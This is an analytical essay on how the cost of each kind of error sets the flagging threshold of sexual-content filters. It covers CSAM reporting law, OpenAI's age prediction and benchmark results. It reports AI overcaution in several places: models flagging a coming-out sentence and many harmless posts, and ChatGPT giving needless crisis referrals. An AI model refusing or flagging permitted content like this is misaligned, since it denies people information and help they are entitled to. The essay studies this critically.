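# Asymmetric error costs as a justification for over-flagging sexual content

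## How a filter's threshold follows from the cost of its errors

Social media platforms and AI developers use automated filters to find sexual content that the law or their own rules prohibit. When a filter flags an item as prohibited or restricted, the result may be removal, a warning label, a chatbot's refusal, a report to the authorities or an account ban. Companies often set these filters to over-flag, meaning that they let little prohibited material past but also flag a good deal of harmless material. The usual defence is that missing an image of child abuse, breaking a law or losing an advertiser is worse than blocking something innocent. Critics reply that the cost of blocking harmless material falls on other people, above all sexual minorities and people looking for health information. Both sides rely on a short piece of decision theory, usually without stating it.

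Suppose a health charity posts a photograph that shows women how to check their breasts for lumps. A filter gives it a score of 0.2 for "sexual", which means an estimated 20% chance that it breaks the platform's rule. The platform flags and removes any item that scores above a set threshold, so the photograph would stay up if the threshold were 0.5 but come down if it were 0.1.

A platform makes a wrong flag, or false positive, when it flags a permitted item, and a miss, or false negative, when it leaves up a prohibited one. If it lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, it also flags every item that scores between those numbers. Some of these items are prohibited, so misses fall, but the others are permitted, so wrong flags rise. The legal scholar Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, cites a study for the European Parliament to show that, at a given level of technical performance, a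 platform can usually reduce misses only by accepting more wrong flags. A better filter, which scores prohibited items higher and permitted items lower, can reduce both errors, but even with the best filter available, the platform still has to choose a threshold.

### The rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general principle for machine classifiers, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. For a filter with two options, p is the probability that an item is prohibited, C(miss) is the cost of a miss, and C(wrong flag) is the cost of a wrong flag. Correct decisions are assumed to cost nothing.

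If the platform leaves the item up, the expected cost is p × C(miss). If the platform flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrong flag). Flagging is cheaper when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(wrong flag).

Collecting the terms in p on the left gives p × (C(miss) + C(wrong flag)) > C(wrong flag). So the platform should flag whenever

p > C(wrong flag) / (C(wrong flag) + C(miss)).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one wrong flag, so setting it doesn't require putting a monetary value on either error.

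| Cost of a miss, in wrong flags | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Software commonly starts from the top row's threshold of 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls this default "most likely not optimal" for the task at hand. The self-examination picture, at 0.2, is exactly at the threshold for a cost ratio of 4, so anyone who thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a wrong flag should flag it, even though it is probably harmless. With a cost ratio of 99, a platform should flag items that are 98% likely to be innocent. The case for over-flagging is therefore sound as arithmetic, and pointing out that most flagged items are harmless does not refute it.

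The derivation doesn't specify the two costs, so the threshold depends on whose costs are counted. A company that counts its own (fines and lost advertising when it misses something, an annoyed user when it flags wrongly) gets the threshold that is rational for the company. Its calculation can leave out external costs, which fall on other people, such as the charity that loses its audience and the women who never see the picture. Showing that a threshold is justified, and not just profitable, requires counting everyone's costs. Doing so can move the threshold in either direction, since the harm to the child in a missed abuse image is also outside the company's accounts.

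### What a platform pays for each extra catch

Across many items, the result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of items that are prohibited. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and its filter has a moderate and an aggressive setting. Recall is the share of prohibited posts that the filter flags, the false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are prohibited.

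| | Moderate setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Prohibited posts caught | 950 | 990 |
| Prohibited posts missed | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 1.9% |

At the moderate setting, the filter wrongly flags only one permitted post in a hundred, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong because permitted posts outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to 1.

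Moving from the moderate to the aggressive setting catches 40 more prohibited posts and wrongly flags 39,960 more permitted ones, or 999 wrong flags for each extra catch. A platform that justifies this move by error costs is in effect treating one miss as at least as bad as 999 wrong flags. The threshold formula gives the same ratio. Of the 40,000 posts that only the aggressive setting flags, 40 (0.1%) are prohibited, and 0.1% is the threshold for a cost ratio of 999.

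The aggressive setting's average of about 50 wrong flags per catch can mislead someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong flag. The moderate setting already makes 950 of those catches at about 10.5 wrong flags each, and the last 40 add 999 wrong flags each. If a wrong flag counts as one unit of cost and a miss as 99, running no filter costs 99,000 units, the moderate setting 14,940 and the aggressive setting 50,940. A person with that cost ratio should therefore want the filter but refuse the aggressive setting. If a miss counts as 10,000 units, the moderate setting costs 509,990 and the aggressive one 149,950, so the aggressive setting is better. A miss is far worse than a wrong flag under both assumptions, so choosing between the settings requires a figure for how much worse it is.

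The base rate matters as much as the cost ratio. If 100,000 of the million posts were prohibited, as might happen in a forum that attracts rule-breakers, and the filter's two error rates stayed the same, precision at the moderate setting would rise from 8.7% to 91%. Each additional prohibited post caught at the aggressive setting would then bring nine more wrong flags. A setting can therefore be justified for the forum but not for the whole platform.

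### Flagging rates in practice

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities on Bluesky, a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. Two team members independently judged each post, and a third settled disagreements, using Bluesky's labels for sexual content, violence, self-harm, threats, intolerance and rudeness. They flagged 2.4% of 1,000 random posts (one table in the paper gives 2.7%). The team then gave the same posts to AI models that read text and images, along with short label descriptions and examples of earlier moderation decisions.

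Several models flagged roughly nine to twenty-three times as much as the humans did. Gemma 3 flagged 28% of the random posts when given typical examples of each label, and 55% when given examples chosen to resemble the post under review. With the same change, Llama 4 went from 23% to 49%. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below 6% throughout, so this much over-flagging is not inherent to AI models. Some of it may have come from the set-up, because the openly downloadable models judged each post three times, once for each group of labels, which gave every post three chances to be flagged. "Rude" accounted for 43% of the wrong flags, so the finding is not mainly about sexual content. But Gemma 3 also wrongly marked 30 posts "sexual" with typical examples, and 176 with examples that resembled the post.

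Written rules worked better, and detailed policy text roughly halved flagging rates. With Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model in the test, reached a precision of 55% and a recall of 67% on random posts, so close to half of its flags were still wrong.

The Bluesky figures also show how the base rate affects precision. With the full policy, Gemma 4 had a precision of 87% on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 75% on unlabelled posts that resembled them, and 42% on random posts. The false positive rates implied by these figures also fell, from roughly three quarters on the labelled posts to about 16% on the look-alikes and between 2 and 3% on random posts. Even so, precision fell because the human annotators had found 84% of the labelled posts unsafe, but only 35% of the look-alikes and hardly any of the random ones.

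Two existing models show a trade-off between catches and wrong flags similar to the one in the invented example. Shieldstral, a specialised safety model, flagged 34% of random posts and caught 96% of the unsafe ones. The general-purpose Mistral model it builds on flagged just under 10% and caught 88%. In a thousand posts, Shieldstral would make about two more catches and about 240 more wrong flags, or about 120 for each extra catch. Because this estimate rests on only two posts, the true figure could easily be half or double that.

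Bluesky's own system errs in the opposite direction. It labels an image as pornography when a vendor's classifier scores it at 0.90 or more for sexual activity. If that score were a true probability, the threshold would imply that a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss. Bluesky probably didn't intend this ratio, and Majumdar and colleagues call the fixed thresholds "potentially arbitrary". On the random posts, the deployed system made no wrong flags and caught 12% of what the human annotators considered unsafe, or about three posts.

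### When the score is not a real probability

The rule takes p as given, so it works only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that its scores match frequencies. Of all the items that score 0.2, for example, one in five should be prohibited. Scores can be far from calibrated. Majumdar and colleagues ran Shieldstral at its default threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to equal costs for both errors. If its scores had been calibrated for Bluesky's traffic, at least half of its flags would have been right, but only 7% were. The excess wrong flags came from the scores, not from a decision that one miss was as bad as a dozen wrong flags.

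Suppose a platform judges a miss to be four times as costly as a wrong flag and so sets its threshold at 0.2, but only one in a hundred of the items that score 0.2 is really prohibited. For items at the threshold, the platform is then acting as if a miss were as costly as 99 wrong flags. It may defend the result by pointing to how serious misses are, but its own cost ratio justifies only as much over-flagging as a ratio of 4 calls for.

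Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured the calibration of six general-purpose language models, most of them small, on about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests. All six were overconfident, because the probabilities they gave their verdicts were well above the share of verdicts that were correct. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the log-odds behind each score by a constant. Fitting the constant separately for each model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

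The correction moves every score closer to 0.5 but none across it, so verdicts at that threshold don't change. It also keeps the items in the same order, so the filter gets no better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. After the correction, Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo 2 7B still missed 54% of harmful ones. But the platform can now set a threshold of 1% or 20% that roughly matches the actual probability of harm, as the formula assumes.

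Even that gain can vanish when the base rate changes. About half of the items in Hu's test are harmful. If a filter is perfectly calibrated for that mix, an item that scores 0.9 has 9 to 1 odds of being harmful. If the same filter runs on traffic in which one item in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful and harmless items look as they did before, the odds become 9 to 999, and the probability drops from 90% to just under 1%. A company that calibrates its filter on a balanced test set and then runs it on ordinary posts will over-flag by a wide margin unless it corrects for the difference.

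Hu also gives a formula for choosing between whole models: R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss. R is the average cost per item, π the base rate, FA the false positive rate, Miss the share of harmful items that the model misses, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a wrong flag. Llama 3.1 8B misses only 8% of harmful items but flags most benign ones, while OLMo 2 7B wrongly flags 10% of benign items. On the test mix, half of which is harmful, Llama has the lower average cost once a miss costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a wrong flag. If only one item in 1,000 is harmful, a miss has to cost about 1,600 times as much. Over-flagging is therefore far easier to defend on test results, where harmful items are plentiful, than on real traffic.

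### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he said, depends on how bad a mistake would be. One should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000, pointing out that researchers also make judgements about acceptable error well before the final verdict, for instance when they decide how to classify an ambiguous sample. Likewise, a company that tells the people labelling its training images to mark doubtful ones as sexual has biased its filter toward flagging before anyone chooses a threshold.

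Douek made the corresponding case for online speech, proposing two principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing speech against other interests, with stronger reasons for heavier restrictions. Probability means accepting that errors are inevitable and choosing which kinds to prefer. Douek proposes these principles because of the scale of moderation. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, and at that scale even an excellent system makes a very large number of mistakes. Lawyers trained in the American free speech tradition tend instead to look at one post at a time and ask whether its author had a right to publish it.

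When platforms sent their human reviewers home during the COVID-19 pandemic, they had to choose openly between more wrongful removals and more missed violations. They relied more on automation and announced that they would make more mistakes, mostly wrongful removals. Douek thinks the choice was unusually easy, because using less automation would have left the platforms unusable, full of spam and harmful misinformation.

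Unequal costs favour flagging only if missing a violation is the worse error. American free speech doctrine also treats one error as much worse than the other, but there it is the wrongful restriction. Douek quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely's summary that false positives "are not to be tolerated". A defender of over-flagging and a defender of that doctrine can use the same formula and disagree only about the numbers they put into it. They could at least argue about those numbers if companies published them. *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* (Ananny, 2019) describes probability as a largely invisible form of platform governance, and Douek, who defends error-balancing in principle, wants much more candour about error rates.

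### Three kinds of material

A filter's "sexual" score can cover three kinds of material, and the harm from misclassifying them differs greatly. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of sexual images or videos of children and is illegal almost everywhere. Lawful adult sexual material, which a platform may still ban, includes pornography, erotic art and suggestive pictures of adults. Non-sexual material about bodies, health or identity includes the self-examination picture and a sentence in Hu's test in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both flagged that sentence as unsafe.

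Whether a flag is wrong depends on the platform's rules. Bluesky has separate labels for pornography, suggestive images, sexual cartoons and nudity without sexual intent, and it allows consensual adult content that carries the right label. The self-examination picture could correctly be labelled as nudity there, but the "porn" label would be wrong. Broad rules can also keep wrong flags out of the statistics. Bluesky's software counts visible underwear towards the "sexual" label, and the vendor's definition of underwear includes sports bras. A filter that labels a runner's photograph "sexual" because it shows a sports bra has followed the rule, so the label would not count as an error, although the runner might well consider it one.

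Lumping the three kinds together also distorts the cost ratio. Defenders of a low threshold usually have CSAM in mind when they say that a miss is intolerable, but the platform's score may cover much more than that. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a CSAM image is as bad as 100,000 wrong flags, missing an item of adult pornography is as bad as one, and one in 10,000 of the prohibited items is CSAM. The average miss is then as bad as about 11 wrong flags, so the threshold for the general "sexual" score should be about 8%. Using the CSAM figure for everything would put it at 0.001%.

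## The child-safety case for flagging too much

The threshold formula leaves the two costs blank. Defenders of over-flagging who argue from child safety fill them in roughly. They hold that a miss is so much worse than a wrong flag that a filter should lean toward flagging, even if nobody can say exactly how much worse. In its strongest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A miss can mean lasting harm to a child.
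2. A wrong flag usually means inconvenience or delay.
3. People can appeal a wrong flag, but nobody can undo abuse.
4. Children cannot protect themselves.
5. So the filter should err toward flagging.

The first three premises are factual, and evidence could refute them by showing that missed material rarely leads to further harm, that wrong flags harm people more than a delay would, or that appeals fail. Premise 4, about what children can foresee and resist, is also factual, but it matters here only because of the moral view that adults owe protection to people who can't protect themselves. The conclusion also depends on a second moral view, that a grave harm to one person can outweigh small burdens on many others. Few people would reject either view, but neither supplies a cost ratio, so the premises establish that the filter should flag too much rather than too little without establishing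 how much over-flagging is justified.

Premise 3 is partly about which errors can be reversed. A platform that hides an item can check it and restore it the next day, but if it leaves up an abuse image, other people may copy the image before the platform deletes it. In the formula, a working appeals process lowers the average cost of a wrong flag, which lowers the threshold. If a permanent wrong flag costs 10 units and one corrected within a day costs 1, a process that corrects nine in ten brings the average down from 10 to 1.9. The premise is weaker where the flag stays in force during the appeal. When OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suspends an account over a suspected request for CSAM, the user can appeal, but according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, filing the appeal does not itself restore access.

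Premise 4 is also a reason to distrust complaints as a guide for setting the threshold. An adult whose photograph disappears knows about it and can object, but a child in an abuse image doesn't know that a filter let the image through, and a 13-year-old whom a chatbot takes for an adult may be glad of the mistake. A company that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will hear mostly about wrong flags and may end up missing too much.

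The argument is most vulnerable in the wording of its first two premises. Premise 1 describes what a miss *can* do and premise 2 what a wrong flag *usually* does, so the argument compares a bad miss with a typical wrong flag. The formula needs the average cost of each. Suppose that 99 wrong flags in 100 cost one unit, and that the hundredth, which ends in a lost livelihood or a police inquiry, costs 1,000. The average is about 11. Suppose also that one miss in 100 does a child harm worth 100,000 units and the others do none, for an average of 1,000. Comparing the worst miss with the usual wrong flag gives a cost ratio of 100,000 and a threshold of 0.001%. Comparing the averages gives a ratio of about 91 and a threshold of about 1%. With these invented figures, the corrected argument still supports a great deal of over-flagging, but the threshold is about a thousand times higher.

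### OpenAI's default for users of uncertain age

OpenAI has applied the argument to people as well as to single items. It uses age prediction to estimate from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18, and it moves flagged accounts to a restricted under-18 version of ChatGPT. A wrong flag puts an adult in the restricted version, while a miss leaves a minor in the adult one.

Before the system existed, OpenAI's chief executive set out the reasoning for it in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and that it will "play it safe" and apply the under-18 rules when it doubts a user's age. His statement that minors need significant protection corresponds to premises 1 and 4. He acknowledged that the policy could compromise adults' privacy, since OpenAI might ask for an identity document in some cases or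 countries, but he called this "a worthy tradeoff". He gave no evidence for the size of the harm on either side, so the post explains OpenAI's priorities without showing that the tradeoff is a good one.

In a companion post the same day, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI admitted that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age. It also promised adults a way to prove their age. This builds premise 3 into the product, because a wrong flag lasts only until the adult supplies proof.

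OpenAI described the system in more detail on 20 January 2026, after the rollout had begun. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. Accounts it classifies as a minor's get extra protection against sexual, romantic or violent role play, gory content, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. For premise 4, OpenAI cites research on child development as showing that teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, perception of risk and susceptibility to peers. That research supports treating teenagers differently, but it doesn't establish how much harm a teenager suffers from using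 the adult version, which the threshold depends on.

Some adults soon experienced the other error and were wrongly flagged as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version. They could reverse the flag by proving their age, but they did not want to because they thought it would invade their privacy.

OpenAI also meant age prediction to let it treat adults more permissively. In October 2025 it announced an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked age prediction to preparations for this mode, which in January OpenAI expected to launch in the first quarter of the year. According to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the age model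 had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that OpenAI's own council of mental-health experts unanimously opposed the launch. People inside the company also warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, a danger to adults that no age filter would remove. OpenAI did not launch the feature that quarter, and said it was delaying it to focus on other products. By early September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

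While adult mode is on hold, OpenAI in effect treats every user as a possible minor where erotica is concerned, and even adults who have proved their age can't get it. Launching the feature would make both kinds of error more harmful. A minor mistaken for an adult could reach erotic conversations as well as the ordinary adult version, and an adult mistaken for a minor would lose more than they do now. The right threshold for flagging could rise or fall, depending on which harm grew faster.

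### What a 12% miss rate would mean

ChatGPT reportedly has about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the age model classified 12% of them as adults, it would misclassify about 12 million minors.

That figure assumes that an error rate from one stage of testing still holds and that it applies to all 100 million. The second assumption is doubtful because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the safeguards without any prediction. If half of them do so and the model misses 12% of the other half, the number falls to 6 million. But if the 12% is already an average over both groups, the model misses 24% of the teenagers who hide their age, and the total is still 12 million. The right calculation depends on whose accounts OpenAI tested. A missed minor is also not necessarily harmed. Until adult mode exists, a teenager in the adult version has fewer safeguards but is not in an erotic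 chat service.

The 12% also doesn't count adults wrongly flagged as minors. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product assessment by an American non-profit that does research and advocacy on children and technology, cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users. That leaves roughly 900 million adults, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would put 9 million adults in the teen version. The table below takes the 12% and the two user counts from these reports, but the other error rates are invented.

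| Setting | Minors missed | Adults in the teen version | Extra adults flagged per extra minor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 12% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 12 million | 45 million | |
| Misses 3% of minors, flags 15% of adults | 3 million | 135 million | 10 |
| Flags everyone | 0 | 900 million | 255 |

Moving from the first setting to the second is fairly easy to defend. Someone who accepts premises 2 and 3 will probably think that leaving a minor in the adult version is at least ten times as bad as asking an adult for a selfie. The second setting wrongly flags so few adults for each extra minor it catches because minors make up about a tenth of users. On the invented platform where only one post in 1,000 was prohibited, the more aggressive setting wrongly flagged 999 posts for each extra prohibited post it caught. An argument for strict age prediction therefore doesn't carry over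 to a filter that searches ordinary posts for something rare, even if both protect children and a miss is equally bad in both.

J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, asked what level of accuracy is "good enough" when the system takes a 13-year-old for an adult. J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, praised OpenAI for erring on the side of safety and pointed out that ChatGPT depends on prediction more than most services do. Other platforms often rely first on an app store or a credit-card check, whereas ChatGPT relies first on a statistical guess. More accurate guesses require observing more of what users do, so reducing both errors together means less privacy, and the formula doesn't count that loss unless someone adds it.

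### When child safety takes absolute priority

The arguments so far all weigh a miss against some number of wrong flags, however large. A stronger version is that child safety comes first, and no amount of inconvenience to adults can justify a single avoidable miss. OpenAI's wording sometimes comes close to this. The first commitment in its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which revised the company's written rules for how its models should behave, is to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals".

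The threshold shrinks as the cost ratio grows, and at a ratio of one million it is about 0.0001%. Absolute priority means no finite ratio is large enough, so the threshold falls to zero and the filter must flag anything with any chance of being prohibited. A statistical model almost never puts that chance at exactly zero, so the filter flags nearly everything regardless of its score. This has almost the same effect as blocking all content without a filter.

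The last row of the table shows this, where catching the final 3 million minors means flagging another 765 million adults. The ratio is far higher on the platform with one prohibited post in 1,000. Going from the aggressive setting to flagging everything there catches the last 10 prohibited posts and takes down 949,050 more permitted ones, or 94,905 for each prohibited post caught.

A defender can instead argue that child safety takes priority only once the risk is more than negligible. This is a reasonable position, but it requires a threshold for which risks are negligible. Anyone who sets it at 0.1% rather than 0.001% has to explain why the extra safety isn't worth having, and the explanation will include the burden it would place on other people. Giving child safety priority also doesn't settle cases where children could be harmed either way, as when a filter that keeps a teenager from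 sexual material also keeps them from advice about abuse.

Absolute rules make more sense for acts than for probabilities. A company can refuse without exception to generate sexual images of children, without weighing the benefits to anyone else. But this rule covers only material that the company knows to be of this kind. It doesn't settle what to do with a picture that scores 0.2, because the company doesn't know whether the picture is such material and could be wrong whether it flags it or not.

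In practice, OpenAI weighs teen safety against the benefits of access. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) repeats the commitment to put teen safety first, but argues against keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood because that would leave them less prepared to use an important technology. Someone who gave safety absolute priority could not argue that way, since a teenager who never opens ChatGPT faces no risk from it. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* likewise recommends "proportionate safeguards", which implies weighing safety against other aims. The miss rate is further evidence, since a system that really sent every doubtful case to the under-18 version would be unlikely to have classed 12% of minors as adults.

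### Critics who find too little caution

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and study features that switch on when OpenAI knows or suspects that a user is between 13 and 17. That day, Torney and Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, welcomed the idea of separate experiences for minors in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but asked how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age. The institute had been testing ChatGPT on teen accounts since July. It repeated its tests after the launch, and on 7 October rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

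To test age prediction, staff registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts (982, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*) in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

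This finding is damaging because OpenAI had said that it would choose the under-18 version whenever it was unsure. A user who says that they are 13 might be joking, but there is at least doubt about whether they are an adult, and OpenAI still didn't give them the under-18 version. The finding doesn't show that the true miss rate is 100%, or that 12% was too low. The model classifies accounts, not prompts, so the sample is a handful of accounts, all of them new and run by testers imitating children. Months of use might reveal that a real teenager's account belongs to a minor.

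The teen version did well on sexual content. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, both before and after the launch. Less direct prompts got through. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as if it were the user's partner. The poor rating came mainly from its responses to mental-health prompts. Common Sense Media had psychiatrists decide in advance which of these prompts called for a referral to a crisis line, a professional or other medical help. ChatGPT provided one in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after. It fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on suicide and self-harm, on disordered eating, and on psychosis and mania. Because the two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, the decline could reflect a change in the underlying model rather than the new teen settings. The institute also did not measure how closely its reviewers agreed.

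A 95% pass mark reflects a judgement about which errors are worse. It allows at most one miss in 20 and puts no comparable limit on wrong flags. The testers still noticed that ChatGPT gave a crisis referral 27 times on 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for one in the experts' view. Common Sense Media did not count a needless referral as a failure in itself, but worried that teenagers who keep seeing them may stop reading them by the time one matters. If that worry is right, wrong flags can harm the children whom the filter is meant to protect, so even someone who cares only about their safety has a reason to want fewer.

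The institute's main recommendation goes further than OpenAI's default. It asks OpenAI to treat every user not verified as an adult as underage, and to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until the company has fixed the problems. Fowler (2026), writing from within the institute, makes the same demand more simply in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, asking OpenAI to make ChatGPT 18+ until its protections work. The threshold for anyone who has not proved their age would then be practically zero.

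The demand is less extreme than flagging every post on a social network, because an adult can remove the flag by passing one check. A wrong flag therefore burdens adults with the check itself, plus whatever they lose if they can't pass it or won't try. For most adults the check may take only a minute and a selfie, but across some 900 million people that is still a large burden. While the ban on teenagers lasted, adults who declined the check would also lose ChatGPT altogether, not just its adult features. Common Sense Media's case therefore depends on how dangerous the present product is to teenagers. Its crisis tests are much more relevant to that question than its role-play tests, so they are better evidence for an age limit on ChatGPT as a whole than for a stricter sexual-content filter.

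### Wrong flags that catch nothing

The premises apply most directly to CSAM, where the child in the picture has already suffered abuse and a miss can let the image circulate or leave the abuser undetected. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier designed to find such images when they are not yet in databases of known material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the US channel for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, helped train and evaluate it. Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that gets abuse images taken offline, worked with NCMEC and others on an accompanying guide for developers.

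Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the new classifier on images uploaded by users and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same amount of abuse. Reviewers at fal, an early partner that hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence alerts as new abuse material. These are the companies' own figures, and the same reports include no independent check of them.

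If OpenAI's estimate is right, then for every 100 images the old tool flagged, the new one flags 52 and catches about as many abusive ones. At least 48 of the old tool's 100 flags must therefore have been wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) notes that fewer wrong flags also mean less work for reviewers. That leaves them more time for abusive images. The child-safety argument justifies wrong flags on the grounds that flagging more images catches more abuse, so however bad a miss is, it gives a company no reason to keep those 48 once a filter that avoids them is available.

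## The legal and commercial reasons to flag too much

A company may want a low threshold even if nobody there finds the child-safety argument convincing. Removing the health charity's self-examination picture will draw a few complaints at most. Leaving up something that a regulator, an advertiser or an app store objects to can bring a fine or the loss of much of the company's income. The best threshold for the company's finances depends on how much each law and business partner makes it pay for each type of error.

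### The American duty to report

Under section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online service that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum fines for failing to do so. A service with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for each later one, compared with $150,000 and $300,000 before. Smaller services can be fined up to $600,000 and $850,000.

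A company faces little legal risk for a wrong report. Section 2258B, the U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, bars civil claims and criminal charges over a company's reporting unless the company acted with intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness. Users have rarely challenged this protection. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting "CSAM"*, searched for earlier cases that mentioned the section and found two, both unsuccessful. By comparison, online services sent nearly 36 million reports in 2023 alone.

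These fines apply only when a company knows about the material and willfully fails to report it, and section 2258A expressly leaves services free not to search for CSAM at all. If a filter scores an abuse image too low to flag it, the company is not fined under this law, because nobody there knew about the image. The fines give companies a strong reason to report doubtful images that a filter or an employee has already picked out, but no reason to look for more.

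Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, so if the government forces a company to search its users' files, a court may exclude what the company finds. Companies still face pressure to search. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over accusations that Aylo had done little to block CSAM. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) argued that the settlement had undermined the legal basis for CSAM prosecutions across the country.

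For about a year, one court decision threatened to make wrong reports expensive. Verizon's cloud-storage contractor, Synchronoss, compared customers' files with digital fingerprints of suspected CSAM and reported matches automatically. It reported two pictures belonging to a customer named Lawshe, who was arrested. He maintains that both showed adults. NCMEC had tagged one fingerprint "apparent" CSAM and the other "unconfirmed". In February 2025 a federal court in Florida held that Synchronoss was immune from suit over the first report but allowed Lawshe to sue over the second, reasoning that an "unconfirmed" tag doesn't amount to knowledge of an apparent violation. Under that ruling, companies would have needed people to check "unconfirmed" matches before reporting them.

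The parties settled in January 2026, and on 2 February the court vacated its decision at their request. Pfefferkorn welcomed this, although she thinks the law encourages over-reporting and points to Amazon, which has admitted reporting too much to avoid missing anything. She worries that companies can't defend millions of automated reports one at a time, and that since no law makes them search for CSAM, some might respond to lawsuits by no longer searching. Making wrong reports more expensive could then increase misses even if the threshold for flagging didn't change.

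### Section 230 and its exceptions

For most other civil claims, American law gives a platform little legal reason to prefer one error to the other. Under Section 230, the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so it is rarely liable for leaving something up. A separate clause, (c)(2)(A), protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, lewd or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

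The imbalance comes from the exceptions to Section 230. The law has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, and in 2018 Congress added another exception through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). FOSTA allows certain civil claims over sex trafficking and some state prosecutions for trafficking or promoting prostitution, but it explicitly leaves clause (c)(2)(A) in force. A service can therefore face a lawsuit over a trafficking advertisement it leaves up, while keeping its protection when it takes down an innocent personal ad.

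Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, closed its American personals section within days of Congress passing FOSTA, saying that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Closing the section amounted to setting the formula's threshold for personal ads at zero.

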